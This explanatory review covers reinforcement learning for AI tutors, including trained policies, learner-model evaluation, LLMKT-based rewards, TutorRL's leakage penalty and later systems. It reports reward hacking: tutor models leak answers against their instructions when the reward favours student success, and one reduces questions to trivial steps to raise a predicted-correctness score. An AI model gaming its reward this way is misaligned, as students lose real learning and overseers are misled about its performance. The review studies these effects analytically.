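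Trained policies succeeded in slightly more than half of the studies, which is a respectable record, but the successes were concentrated in certain kinds of task. When students had to memorise separate facts, such as vocabulary, trained policies won in 11 of 14 studies. Researchers had good models of forgetting for these tasks, and two of the three exceptions used a model that left forgetting out. Most studies of artificial concepts, like Rafferty's number rules, also favoured the trained policies.

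Results were less clear when the program chose the kind of activity, such as whether to show a worked example or set a problem. Four of ten such studies found an overall advantage for reinforcement learning, and another four found one only for weaker students. Min Chi and colleagues, for instance, used records of earlier sessions to train a physics tutor to decide when to tell students the next step and when to ask them for it. Psychologists already had a rough rule for such choices, based on the finding that beginners tend to gain more from worked examples and advanced students from solving problems themselves. Most of the studies compared their policies with random choice, so they don't establish whether reinforcement learning improves on that rule.

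No trained policy clearly outperformed the alternatives when the program had to order topics that build on each other, as in most school mathematics. A student's ability to learn the next topic can depend on everything that came before, so a model needs a lot of data to capture this. Most of the students in these studies were also learning the same material in class, which made any effect of the software harder to detect. Across all types of task, only three of 15 studies in ordinary classrooms found a clear advantage for the trained policy.

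Weak comparisons explain some of the success. Of the 24 studies that the reviewers counted as finding a benefit, overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the policy only with random choice or with other policies that nobody had shown to be good. Only 6 of the other 17 studies did so. Random choice isn't always a poor way to teach, because it spaces out practice on each fact and because worked examples and problems are both useful. Still, a policy that beats it may be no better than what an experienced teacher would do.

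### Testing a policy on several learner models

The reviewers noticed that researchers had predicted success in several studies that then failed, including the reviewers' own first experiment. In each case, the researchers had fitted a model of the learner to old data, then used that same model both to find a policy and to estimate how well it would do. If the model overestimates how much students learn from an activity, the policy will choose that activity often, and the estimate of the policy's results will be too high.

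Their remedy, which they proposed in 2017, is the robust evaluation matrix. The researcher fits several plausible but different learner models to existing data and simulates every candidate policy with each one. The results form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each learner model. A policy that does well in only one column may depend on a peculiarity of that model, so one that does well in all of them is a safer choice. The table of Ben's estimates is a small example. Stopping after two correct answers looks fine if the guess rate is 0.2 but poor if it is 0.5, while stopping after four is safe in both cases, though it adds some unnecessary practice.

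Researchers can also judge a new policy from records of real students, as Travis Mandel and colleagues did for an educational game in 2014. This avoids relying on a learner model, but it needs a lot of data when a lesson involves many decisions.

In their second fractions experiment, the reviewers used the matrix to pick a simple policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills the student seemed to have mastered. All the models predicted that it would beat the baseline, by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test. They then tried it on 220 fourth and fifth graders. The average score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline.

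All the models were built on the same wrong assumption, that each problem would take as long as it had in the earlier data. In that data, children usually reached the quick problems after plenty of practice. The new policy put these problems at the start, where they took longer. The children also came from a different population than those in the earlier data. Testing on several models can catch an error that only some of them make, but not one that they all share because of common data or assumptions. The same limit applies to a tutor tested on several language models simulating students, if all of them were trained on similar text.

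### A guide that learned from real children

A tutoring system can also adjust its policy directly to results, without a model of the learner. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system that assigned activities in an online course without labels for the skills they involved or any earlier data from the course. It compared favourably with two other ways of assigning work when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

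*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a more conversational tutor that used reinforcement learning. Children in grades 3 to 5 worked out the volume and weight of a box of chocolates as part of a story, guided by a cartoon monster. When a child wrote to it, the guide could give a direct hint, ask a leading question such as whether the child had heard of a unit cube, offer encouragement or just reply with a smiley. It chose its response based on eight pieces of information, including the child's grade, pretest score, maths anxiety and number of failed attempts.

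After each child finished, the guide received a reward:

questions gained − 0.013 × hints + 0.1 × "helpful" clicks − 8 if the child quit

"Questions gained" is the number of items on an eight-question test that the child got wrong before the lesson and right afterwards. The weights are odd. It takes 77 hints to cancel out one gained question, so the penalty hardly discourages hints, while ten clicks on the "helpful?" button are worth as much as a gained question. The formula also ignores questions that a child got right before and wrong afterwards. A child who gains two and loses two others counts as a success, although the total score hasn't changed.

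Ruan and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated children, which helped them choose a network small enough to learn from a few hundred lessons. They then trained the guide on real children. In the first study, 269 children worked with the guide while it was still learning, and 70 did the same maths without a guide, story or hints. After excluding children who had taken a test twice, the researchers found that scores rose by an average of 0.84 points with the guide and 0.44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The policy was still changing considerably when the study ended, probably because each update used data from only about ten children and some children had little left to learn.

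For a second study, the researchers trained a fixed policy to imitate the average behaviour of the changing one and tested it on children from a broader range of backgrounds. The analysis included only 35 children. Those with the guide gained 0.7 points and the others lost 0.22, but the difference was again not significant.

The children who started with 0 to 2 points did better. With the guide, they gained about 2 points in the first study and 2.3 in the second. Some of that gain would have happened anyway, because children who do badly on one test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next. Comparing them with low scorers who didn't have the guide is therefore more informative. Those with the guide gained more in both studies, but the difference was significant only in the second, which had seven low scorers with the guide and five without, and it was no longer significant after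 the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

This fits the review, in which several policies helped only weaker students, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible. The children with the guide also had a story, hints and someone to write to. An earlier study had found that a story with ordinary hints didn't help, so Ruan and colleagues credit the guide. To find out whether the guide's choices mattered, they would have needed a third group with the same story and messages but a guide that chose at random.

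The fixed policy treated children differently, mainly according to their pretest scores and maths anxiety. The other information had almost no influence on its choices. Children with higher pretest scores were more likely to get direct hints, while those with lower scores and high anxiety got more leading questions. The guide could give too many hints, but it could choose only among messages that educators and designers had written in advance, in a fixed order for each task.

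## Rewarding the student's predicted next answer

A language model can write any message, so training one as a tutor requires a way to score messages that nobody has tried on a student. One way that takes little compute is to predict whether the student's next reply will be correct, which requires no simulated conversation or post-test. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a small tutor model on a reward of this kind in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. However, such a reward favors success during practice, and in Atkinson's vocabulary experiment the method that produced the most correct answers during practice led to the least learning.

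Earlier preference training for tutors left the student's answers out of the reward. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a student with biology questions and collected two replies to each message, one from a GPT-4 tutor and one from a smaller model. Each reply came with labels for how the tutor judged the student's answer, what kind of help it chose and how far the student had got. Where the labels differed, the researchers assumed that GPT-4 had taught better and trained the smaller model to prefer its reply. After DPO, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's 77% of the time, up from 64%. This training rewarded agreement with GPT-4's teaching decisions, whether or not they help students learn.

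### Predicting the reply

Scarlatos and colleagues took their predictor, LLMKT, from Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*. LLMKT extends knowledge tracing from exercises to conversations. GPT-4o first went through recorded tutoring conversations, marked the student's replies right or wrong, and listed the school-maths skills that each of the tutor's questions called for. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to read a conversation up to the tutor's latest message and estimate the chance that the student has each skill. The predicted chance of a correct reply is the average of these estimates:

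*y* = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ) / *k*

In one conversation, a real student was using Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, to find a point Y on the line from X to Z, with XY three times as long as YZ. The tutor asked what information mattered. LLMKT's estimates for four skills averaged 0.53, and the student correctly worked out the distance from X to Z. When the tutor then asked how to use that distance to find Y, the average was 0.33, and the student mistakenly divided the distance by 3 instead of 4.

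Both questions required dividing a line in a given ratio. LLMKT's estimate for that skill fell from 0.62 to 0.35, although the student had just answered correctly. The researchers attribute the drop to the second question being harder. Accounting for difficulty makes for good predictions, but the estimate then reflects the difficulty of the question, which the tutor chooses, as well as what the student knows.

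The usual measure of such a predictor is its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct reply a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. LLMKT reaches about 0.76 on the conversations in *MathDial* (2023), in which paid workers tutored GPT-3.5 playing a student, but only 0.66 on 153 Khanmigo conversations with real students. Having so few conversations makes training harder, but it is probably not the only reason for the lower AUC. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of just 0.65 with nearly 2,000 conversations between human tutors and real students on Eedi, a maths platform.

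A predictor can also get a good AUC by distinguishing strong students from weak ones. Training a tutor requires the predictor to compare several possible messages to the same student at the same moment, and LLMKT's AUC of 0.76 doesn't measure how well it does that.

### From predictions to a trained tutor

Scarlatos and colleagues trained their tutor in four steps.

1. They collected four candidate messages for each turn of a conversation. One was the human tutor's own. GPT-4o wrote another, with instructions that described good teaching and asked for a message likely to get a correct reply. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the other two with only a general instruction to act as a maths tutor. The smallest model was there mainly to supply bad examples.
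2. They scored each message. LLMKT supplied *y*. GPT-4o checked whether the message was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It then gave an overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to a number *r* between 0 and 1. The score was *s* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*, with λ normally set to 0.5.
3. They paired messages from the same turn whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out near-ties. Two messages with the same rating formed a pair only if their predicted chances of a correct reply differed by more than 0.2.
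4. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate about 3,000 of GPT-4o's messages, a step called distillation. They then used DPO on 9,662 pairs to make the higher-scoring messages more likely.

No student, real or simulated, replied to the new messages during training. LLMKT only supplied the chance that a reply would be correct. On conversations that the researchers had held back for testing, the results were:

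| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's rating out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama with instructions only | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama imitating human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama imitating GPT-4o, then DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Nearly all of the improvement in predicted correctness came from DPO. GPT-4o was explicitly told to get a correct reply from the student and still reached only 0.49. The human tutors' ratings were low partly because many of their messages were short and just told the student to try again.

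LLMKT produced both the reward and the 0.65 score, so the table shows that training raised the score it targeted, but not that students would answer correctly more often.

The researchers also trained versions with λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. More weight on the predicted reply generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rating. But raising λ from 0.75 to 1 did not increase predicted correctness further, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 reduced the rating, even though the score was then based only on the rating. A little of each objective seems to have helped with the other, and values from 0.5 to 0.75 balanced the two reasonably well.

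### Fifty divided by two

In one test problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. By the third turn, the student has worked out that each dozen sells for $60 but calls this the profit, without subtracting what Chloe paid.

The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost Chloe something and told the student to try again. LLMKT predicted a 0.33 chance of a correct reply, and GPT-4o rated the message 4. As a tutor, GPT-4o worked out the cost and profit for a half dozen, $25 and $5, and left the student to calculate the total. Its message had a predicted chance of 0.59 and a rating of 10. The trained tutor suggested first finding what Chloe paid for a half dozen and ended by asking, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Its message had a predicted chance of 0.84 and a rating of 10.

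Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised predicted correctness mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks like this, though it had not been instructed to. Most of its tasks took more thought than this one. In another conversation, for example, it asked how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute, so the student had to decide what to do with the numbers.

The strawberry question is weak teaching because the student can answer 25 without noticing that profit means subtracting the cost. The student was also already one step from the profit on a dozen, $60 − $50. The human tutor's message scored lowest, but it was the only one that pointed out the mistake and left the student to correct it. The rating offers little protection against questions like the strawberry one, because its item on withholding answers covers only the final answer, so a tutor can do all the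 planning for the student and still pass.

### Scaffolding or an easier question

Teachers often break a problem into parts, and educators call temporary support of this kind scaffolding. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) points out that such support should fade as the learner takes over, and that support that never fades leads to dependence. Whether the question about $50 is scaffolding therefore depends on what the tutor asks next. The tutor could ask what the student wants to do with the $25. If it instead asks for 30 − 25 and then for 5 × 100, the student would reach the correct profit of $500 without making a single decision, and each question would probably earn a high reward.

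Researchers in mathematics teaching call this the difference between funneling and focusing. In funneling, the teacher's questions lead students along a fixed procedure, while in focusing, the questions draw students' attention to what matters in the problem. *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems* (2022) cites Terry Wood's 1994 work for this distinction. Asking what the $60 stands for would be focusing. *PIVOT* (2026), a method for steering tutor models, has a separate category for messages that leave the student only one short completion, and "$50 divided by 2" fits that category.

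Huang and colleagues' model shows why the reward can't tell teaching from simplifying. They estimate the student's ability and the question's difficulty separately, then combine them with a standard formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

Here α sets how sharply the chance of a correct answer changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. With α = 1 and ability equal to difficulty, the chance is 0.5. Either raising ability or lowering difficulty by one unit increases it to 0.73. The tutor can ask an easier question in one message, while raising the student's ability usually takes longer.

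One of the Eedi conversations shows that a student can answer an easy question correctly and still not understand the problem. The problem had a bar made of four boxes, with the number 15 spanning three of them. After the student gave two wrong answers, the tutor asked how many boxes the bar had, and the estimated difficulty dropped from 0.67 to 0.36. The student correctly said 4. The tutor then asked twice how many boxes the 15 covered. The student was wrong both times, and the tutor finally pointed out that it was three.

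The ability and difficulty estimates are useful for explaining the reward, but they are not yet reliable enough to justify rewarding gains in estimated ability instead of correct replies. In this conversation, the ability estimate rose at every turn, from 0.22 to 0.63, while the student got four of five questions wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as gradual learning, though there is little sign of it in the answers. Their difficulty estimates also correlated only 0.37 with how often students got each skill wrong.

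### What two human judges thought

Scarlatos and colleagues asked two university students to judge tutor messages at 50 points, five in each of ten conversations. At each point, the judges ranked messages from the human tutor, GPT-4o and the trained tutor by how likely each was to get a correct reply, without knowing which was which. The trained tutor's average rank was 1.75, against 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors. The judges also rated its teaching highest, at 8.55, against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. All the trained tutor's advantages were statistically significant, although the 50 points were not all independent, since they came from only ten conversations.

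The two judges hardly agreed about individual messages. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. τ was 0.06 between the judges and averaged 0.08 between each judge and LLMKT. Without ties, 0.06 would mean the judges put a pair of messages in the same order 53% of the time. The averages can still favor the trained tutor, because a slight shared preference adds up over many rankings.

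Such low agreement doesn't prove LLMKT wrong, because the judges also disagreed with each other and, as Scarlatos and colleagues note, LLMKT often gave the candidates nearly equal chances. But DPO learns from this kind of comparison, between messages at the same point in a conversation, so the reward has little independent support where training relies on it most. Giving similar students different messages at the same point and recording their replies would be a much better test.

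Random errors in LLMKT's predictions would tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but its tendency to favor small questions would not. Students do answer easier questions correctly more often, so even a perfect predictor would push the tutor toward small questions.

### One turn at a time

The reward also undervalues questions that a tutor asks to find out what the student knows. An answer is most informative when the predicted chance that it will be right is near 0.5. The tutor learns little from a question that the student is almost certain to get right, yet that question earns nearly twice as much from this part of the score. The planning methods of Rafferty and colleagues could choose a quiz question because its answer would improve later teaching, but a reward based only on the next reply doesn't count that benefit.

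Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested a related short-sighted metric on lesson plans. It scored each choice in a sequence of five activities separately and averaged the results. After they fine-tuned a model to do better on its weakest cases, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but ratings from 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in every activity. LLMKT is less limited than this metric because it uses the conversation so far, but it also doesn't account for what a message makes possible later.

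Another weakness of the reward is that LLMKT learned from conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student, and simulated students can be poor at reproducing real students' mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the newer GPT-4.1 simple instructions to act as a student in real Eedi conversations. When the real student had made an error, the model made the same one only about 2% of the time.

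The tutoring moves associated with success can also differ between simulated and real students. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) found that giving away part or all of the answer was associated with less success in *MathDial*, where GPT-3.5 plays the student. On an algebra forum for real students, explanations and instructions were associated with more success. Forum posts differ from tutoring sessions, and tutors may give answers mainly to students who are already stuck, so these patterns don't show which approach works better. They are still a reason to doubt that a reward learned from GPT-3.5's responses is suitable for tutoring a child.

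Scarlatos and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their work is the lack of real students. They also suggest optimising for longer-term results, such as how students do on a test after the conversation.

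## Rewarding the student's success after the conversation

TutorRL (2025) follows a suggestion by Scarlatos and colleagues and bases the reward on a test after the conversation. This can reward the tutor for a question that only helps the student three turns later. But it also gives the tutor an incentive to tell the student the answer, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract a penalty when the tutor does so. Their experiments show how the size of that penalty changes what the tutor learns.

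### A conversation and its test

The maths problems come from BigMath, a large collection with known answers. The researchers chose problems of medium to high difficulty with a single numerical answer, and used 10,000 for training and 500 for testing. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solves about 25% of these problems alone. The tutor starts out as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solves 66%. The tutor sees the problem but not its solution, so it often has to guide a student towards an answer it can't reliably find itself.

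The student is told to act like a student, let the tutor guide it and expect a test at the end. The tutor is told not to reveal the answer. In some conversations the student begins with an attempted solution, and in others the tutor speaks first. They can exchange up to 16 messages, though the tutor may stop earlier. The student then writes eight full solutions to the same problem. This whole process runs eight times for each problem, and GRPO compares the results. One training run takes about two days on four graphics processors and costs around $400.

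A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads each transcript four times. On two readings it looks for answer leakage, such as giving the full answer at the start or working through the whole solution without involving the student. The tutor is allowed to confirm sound reasoning and correct mistakes. On the other two, it checks what the researchers call helpfulness and rejects tutors that write very long messages, do most of the talking or switch languages.

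A conversation passes only if all four verdicts are favorable. This makes it harder for a bad conversation to pass, but it also rejects more good ones. If each verdict were wrong for 5% of good conversations, and these errors were independent, about 19% of good conversations would fail.

None of the four readings measures whether the tutor's maths is right. In one conversation that the researchers present as good guidance, the student has to work out what someone should have got after pressing the square-root key instead of the squaring key and getting 9. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer was 6,561. The trained tutor led the student to answer 81 and congratulated the student. Only the test can penalise a mistake like this, because the student's answer won't match the known solution.

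### The price of a leak

The main part of the reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where r_sol is the share of the student's eight solutions that are correct, and r_ped is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation on every reading and 0 otherwise. An accepted conversation therefore earns r_sol, while a rejected one earns r_sol − λ. The researchers set λ, the leakage penalty, before training. They also add 0.1 when the tutor ends the conversation itself and subtract 0.5 when a message runs over the length limit.

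Suppose the tutor gives the answer away in one conversation and the student then gets 6 of 8 solutions right. In another conversation about the same problem, the tutor only asks questions and gives hints, and the student gets 3 of 8. The judge rejects the first conversation and accepts the second:

| Penalty λ | Reward for the leaking conversation | Reward for the honest conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
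| 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | 0.375 |

Training makes the tutor more likely to leak at λ = 0.25, despite the penalty for each leak, and less likely at λ = 0.75. The two conversations get the same reward at λ = 0.375, the difference between their solve rates.

No solve rate can exceed 1, so when λ is above 1, every accepted conversation gets a higher reward than every rejected one. Raising λ further still affects what the tutor does, because the tutor can't be sure which conversations the judge will reject. Suppose a generous hint raises the student's solve rate by 0.20 but also raises the chance of rejection by 15 percentage points. The added risk lowers the average reward by 0.15 × λ. That is about 0.19 at λ = 1.25, so the hint is just worth giving, and about 0.23 at λ = 1.5, so the tutor does better without it.

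The penalty has no effect if the judge rejects all eight conversations about a problem. Each reward drops by the same amount, so training still favors whichever leak led to the most correct solutions. The researchers also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected conversation gets a reward of −λ regardless of the student's solve rate. If the judge rejects all eight, their rewards are equal, and the tutor learns nothing from their solve rates. In the example above, the honest conversation gets the highest reward under the hard version at either value of λ.

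### What happened as the penalty rose

On the 500 test problems, the researchers measured the learning gain in percentage points and the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer. Gemma 3 27B, which is from a different model family than the training judge, judged leakage. The researchers also rated the teaching quality of the tutor's messages with a scoring model from MathTutorBench, a set of tests for tutoring models. Training never used this score.

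| Tutor | Learning gain | Conversations with a leak | Teaching score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |

With no penalty, the tutor leaked the answer three times as often as before training, although its instructions still prohibited this. In one conversation after training, the student had to add up all the solutions of an equation. In its first message, the tutor worked through the possible cases, found the five solutions and gave their sum.

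Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leakage by 64 points and lowered the learning gain by only 5. Further cuts in leakage reduced the gain by more per point. Raising λ from 0.75 to 1.5 cut leakage by another 5 points and lowered the gain by 4.

The curve isn't smooth, though. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one trained at 0.75, and its student gained slightly less. The tutor trained at 1.25 did better than the one trained at 1.0 on both measures. The difference between 10.6% and 18.4% leakage is too large to be chance variation on 500 test problems, so the training runs themselves probably turned out differently. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that training on simulated conversations can be unstable. The table is good evidence that a substantial penalty reduces leakage, but it doesn't show whether 0.75 is a better setting than 1.25.

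The hard version leaked about as rarely as the tutor trained at λ = 1.5, but its student gained much less (12.6 versus 21.2). When the researchers let the tutor write private notes before each message, the hard version's gain rose to 20.5, while the gain at λ = 1.5 fell to 17.0. Such inconsistent effects are another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

Another tutor was rewarded only for satisfying the judge, not for the student's success. It leaked in only 3.4% of conversations, but its student gained 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. Its teaching score of 3.9 matched that of the tutor trained at λ = 0.75, whose student gained 25.3 points. A tutor's messages can therefore get high teaching scores from a model but do little to improve the student's results.

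### Why telling raises the score

The trade-off comes from how TutorRL tests the student. It gives the student the whole conversation, says that the teacher has gone, and asks for a complete solution to the problem they just discussed. If the tutor has given the answer, the student can copy it, as Ana did. Macina and colleagues, who include two of TutorRL's developers, point out that giving the answer is then the easiest way to raise the learning part of the reward, so the penalty has to counteract this incentive.

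The result for λ = 0 fits this explanation. The student's success rate rose by 36 points, from about 25% to about 60%, which is close to the 66% that the tutor could solve by itself before training. If a tutor teaches by giving answers, its student can't do much better than the tutor would alone, because a wrong answer doesn't help the student.

If the leakage figures are right, copying can't explain all the gains. At λ = 0.75, the tutor leaked in 10.6% of conversations. Even if each of these had taken the student from 0% to 100%, they would account for only 10.6 of the 25.3 points. However, the measured leakage depends heavily on the judge. Macina and colleagues later tested a TutorRL model with a different judge and set-up, and found leaks in 83% of conversations.

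Even if the tutor doesn't reveal the answer, a higher solve rate may not reflect learning in the sense that matters for a child. A hint that sets up the right equation for one problem raises the solve rate even if the student doesn't understand why the equation is right. The student can also reuse its own correct steps from the conversation.

Adak and colleagues summarise TutorRL as showing that pushing for immediate success increases leakage, while stricter teaching standards lower short-term success. That is accurate for this test, but on a different test, telling students the answer might not raise their scores at all. The results therefore don't show that teaching well generally conflicts with helping students succeed.

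### Other tutors on the same test

The researchers also trained the same 7B model in two simpler ways. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they had it imitate about 14,000 examples from conversations that the judge had accepted. For multi-turn DPO, they used 36,000 pairs of whole conversations about the same problem and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher reward. They compared the results with larger models and with tutors from other developers:

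| Tutor | Learning gain | Conversations with a leak | Teaching score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| TutorRL, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 61.0% | 1.8 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

After either SFT or DPO, the model leaked more often than before training, even though SFT used only conversations that had passed the judge. Both methods also used more problems than TutorRL, 30% of the collection compared with about 20%. One likely reason for their weaker results is that they learned from a fixed set of conversations.

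The November 2024 version of GPT-4o produced a slightly larger gain than TutorRL but leaked the solution more than twice as often. Among the untrained Qwen models, the gain rose steadily with size, from 5.2 points at 3B to 38.7 at 72B. Larger models solve more problems correctly, which helps the student whether the tutor explains the solution or just states it.

By contrast, LearnLM, Google's family of models for teaching, hardly ever leaked and had the best teaching score, but its student gained only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that its training penalised leaks too heavily, so it holds back when a student needs more direct help. Alternatively, its questions may suit people better than they suit Llama. A child may remember a method when asked the right question, while a small language model that can't solve the problem may need to be given more of the solution. The test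 can't distinguish these explanations because all the students are copies of one model.

The small gain with LearnLM suggests that discussing a problem with a tutor that reveals little doesn't improve the student's answers much, so most of TutorRL's larger gain probably comes from something in the tutor's messages.

### What the tutor kept and what it lost

Training on tutoring transcripts can weaken a model's maths, so the researchers checked whether their method did the same, using the hard version with λ = 1.0. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6% for the hard version and to 66.0% for the model trained by SFT. On GSM8K, which has easier word problems, it fell from 86.8% to 86.1% for the hard version and to 79.5% for the SFT model.

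This is a clear advantage over imitation, but multi-turn DPO did no damage either, scoring 76.4% and 87.0%. The tutors with the better balance of gain and leakage also lost more accuracy than the hard version did. On the problem-solving part of MathTutorBench, their accuracy fell from 87% before training to 79% at λ = 0.75 and 83% at λ = 1.25.

TutorRL didn't make the model better at finding mistakes. Before training, the model scored 0.39 out of 1 at locating the error in a student's work, and the tutors trained at 0.75 and 1.25 scored 0.36 and 0.35. SFT raised the score to 0.45. The reward credits a tutor for identifying an error only if that improves the student's final answer, and steering the student to a correct solution may work just as well without identifying the error.

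The researchers acknowledge that they trained the tutor with only one student model, which can't represent the variety of real learners, and only on maths. They also warn that a badly chosen penalty or an incomplete reward could lead the tutor to learn shortcuts, and they advise testing it with users before deploying it.

### Other rewards based on what the student does next

Several later systems also reward a teacher model for a student model's results, but they differ in what counts as success. *WST* (2025) has a teacher model write one set of instructions for another model, with no conversation. The reward is the second model's average result with the instructions minus its average over ten attempts without them. Because the aim is for a weak teacher model to get better output from a stronger one, it matters less whether the stronger model can later do well without help.

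*StudentSim* (2026) applies the idea to chess. Its simulated student, a model trained to respond as learners do, reads the tutor's advice and chooses a move again. The quality of that move determines the reward. An advantage of chess is that moves can be graded by degree, rather than only marked right or wrong like numerical answers. Competitive players preferred the resulting tutor's advice to that of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, which suggests that the choice of simulated student affects what the tutor learns.

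*UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the final test with a reward for every turn. One part of the reward measures how likely the student model is to reply correctly after each tutor message, and how close its actual reply comes to a correct one. For a second part, the researchers estimate which of five hint levels would make a correct reply most likely, then reward the tutor for choosing the next less explicit level. The reward is closer to predicting the student's next answer than to testing the student afterwards, but the second part discourages the tutor from always making the question as easy as possible.

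On TutorRL's test, UCO's student gained 30.2 points and its tutor leaked in 12.9% of conversations, compared with 29.1 points and 15.1% for TutorRL at λ = 1.25. These differences are smaller than those between some neighbouring values of λ, so they are weak evidence that the new reward is better. The part of the reward for choosing the hint level seems to have contributed most. Without it, the gain fell to 23.5 points and leakage rose to 20.2%. *PEARL* (2026) moves further from the student's results by having a judge model score the whole conversation on several aspects of teaching.

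*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the test after the conversation and rewards the rise in the student's solve rate on the same problem. To block leaks, a model checks each tutor message for the final answer. If it finds the answer, the student never sees the message and replies with a fixed complaint, so the leak can't raise the solve rate. The blocked message also gets no reward, so it scores worse than messages in other conversations that reached the student and helped. However, the check covers only the final answer, so the tutor may still work through every step before it.

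Sherpa's students also block the wrong kind of help. One student wants an explanation of its latest mistake, while another wants to compare two methods, and the tutor has to discover these preferences from the students' complaints. Across seven kinds of student, the average solve rate was 36% without a tutor, 52.7% with a tutor trained by TutorRL's method and 69.0% with Sherpa. When Xu and colleagues trained their tutor only with students that had no such preferences, the rate was just 52.0%. Most of Sherpa's lead therefore comes from training with students that have preferences, and little of it from blocking leaks instead of penalising them.

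The researchers then added a penalty for each blocked message. A penalty of 0.25 lowered the tutor's average teaching score on MathTutorBench from 79.2% to 70.6%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowered it to 66.0%. They conclude that penalties based on fixed criteria make a tutor less adaptable. But they penalised the wrong kind of help as well as leaks, and a tutor can only find out what kind of help a student wants by trying one. The lower scores are therefore better evidence against penalising those attempts than against penalising leaks. In TutorRL, where a leaked answer reaches the student and stays in view during the test, removing the penalty led to leaks in nine out of ten conversations.

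## Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

TutorRL needs a leakage penalty because its test rewards tutors for giving away the answer. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues instead rewarded their Eduardo tutors for how well the student did on a problem it hadn't discussed, with the tutor's messages hidden from the student. In their experiments, giving away the solution no longer improved the student's results, but the tutor still did it in most conversations unless the researchers also penalised it.

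They set three conditions for a reward that favors teaching over telling:

1. **Transfer.** The post-test uses a new problem that needs the same method.
2. **Student notes only.** During the post-test, the student sees its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's.
3. **A cost for telling.** A conversation in which the tutor hands over the solution earns a fixed negative reward.

Much of the rest of the setup resembles TutorRL. The student is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the tutor sees the problem but not its answer. The researchers trained tutors from Qwen models of four sizes, from 4 billion parameters (4B) to 27 billion.

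### A matching problem for every lesson

One pair from the test set looks like this:

- **Tutored problem:** *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0. Find *m*² − 2*m* + 1. (Answer: 8)
- **New problem:** *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0. Find *r*² − 5*r* + 10. (Answer: 14)

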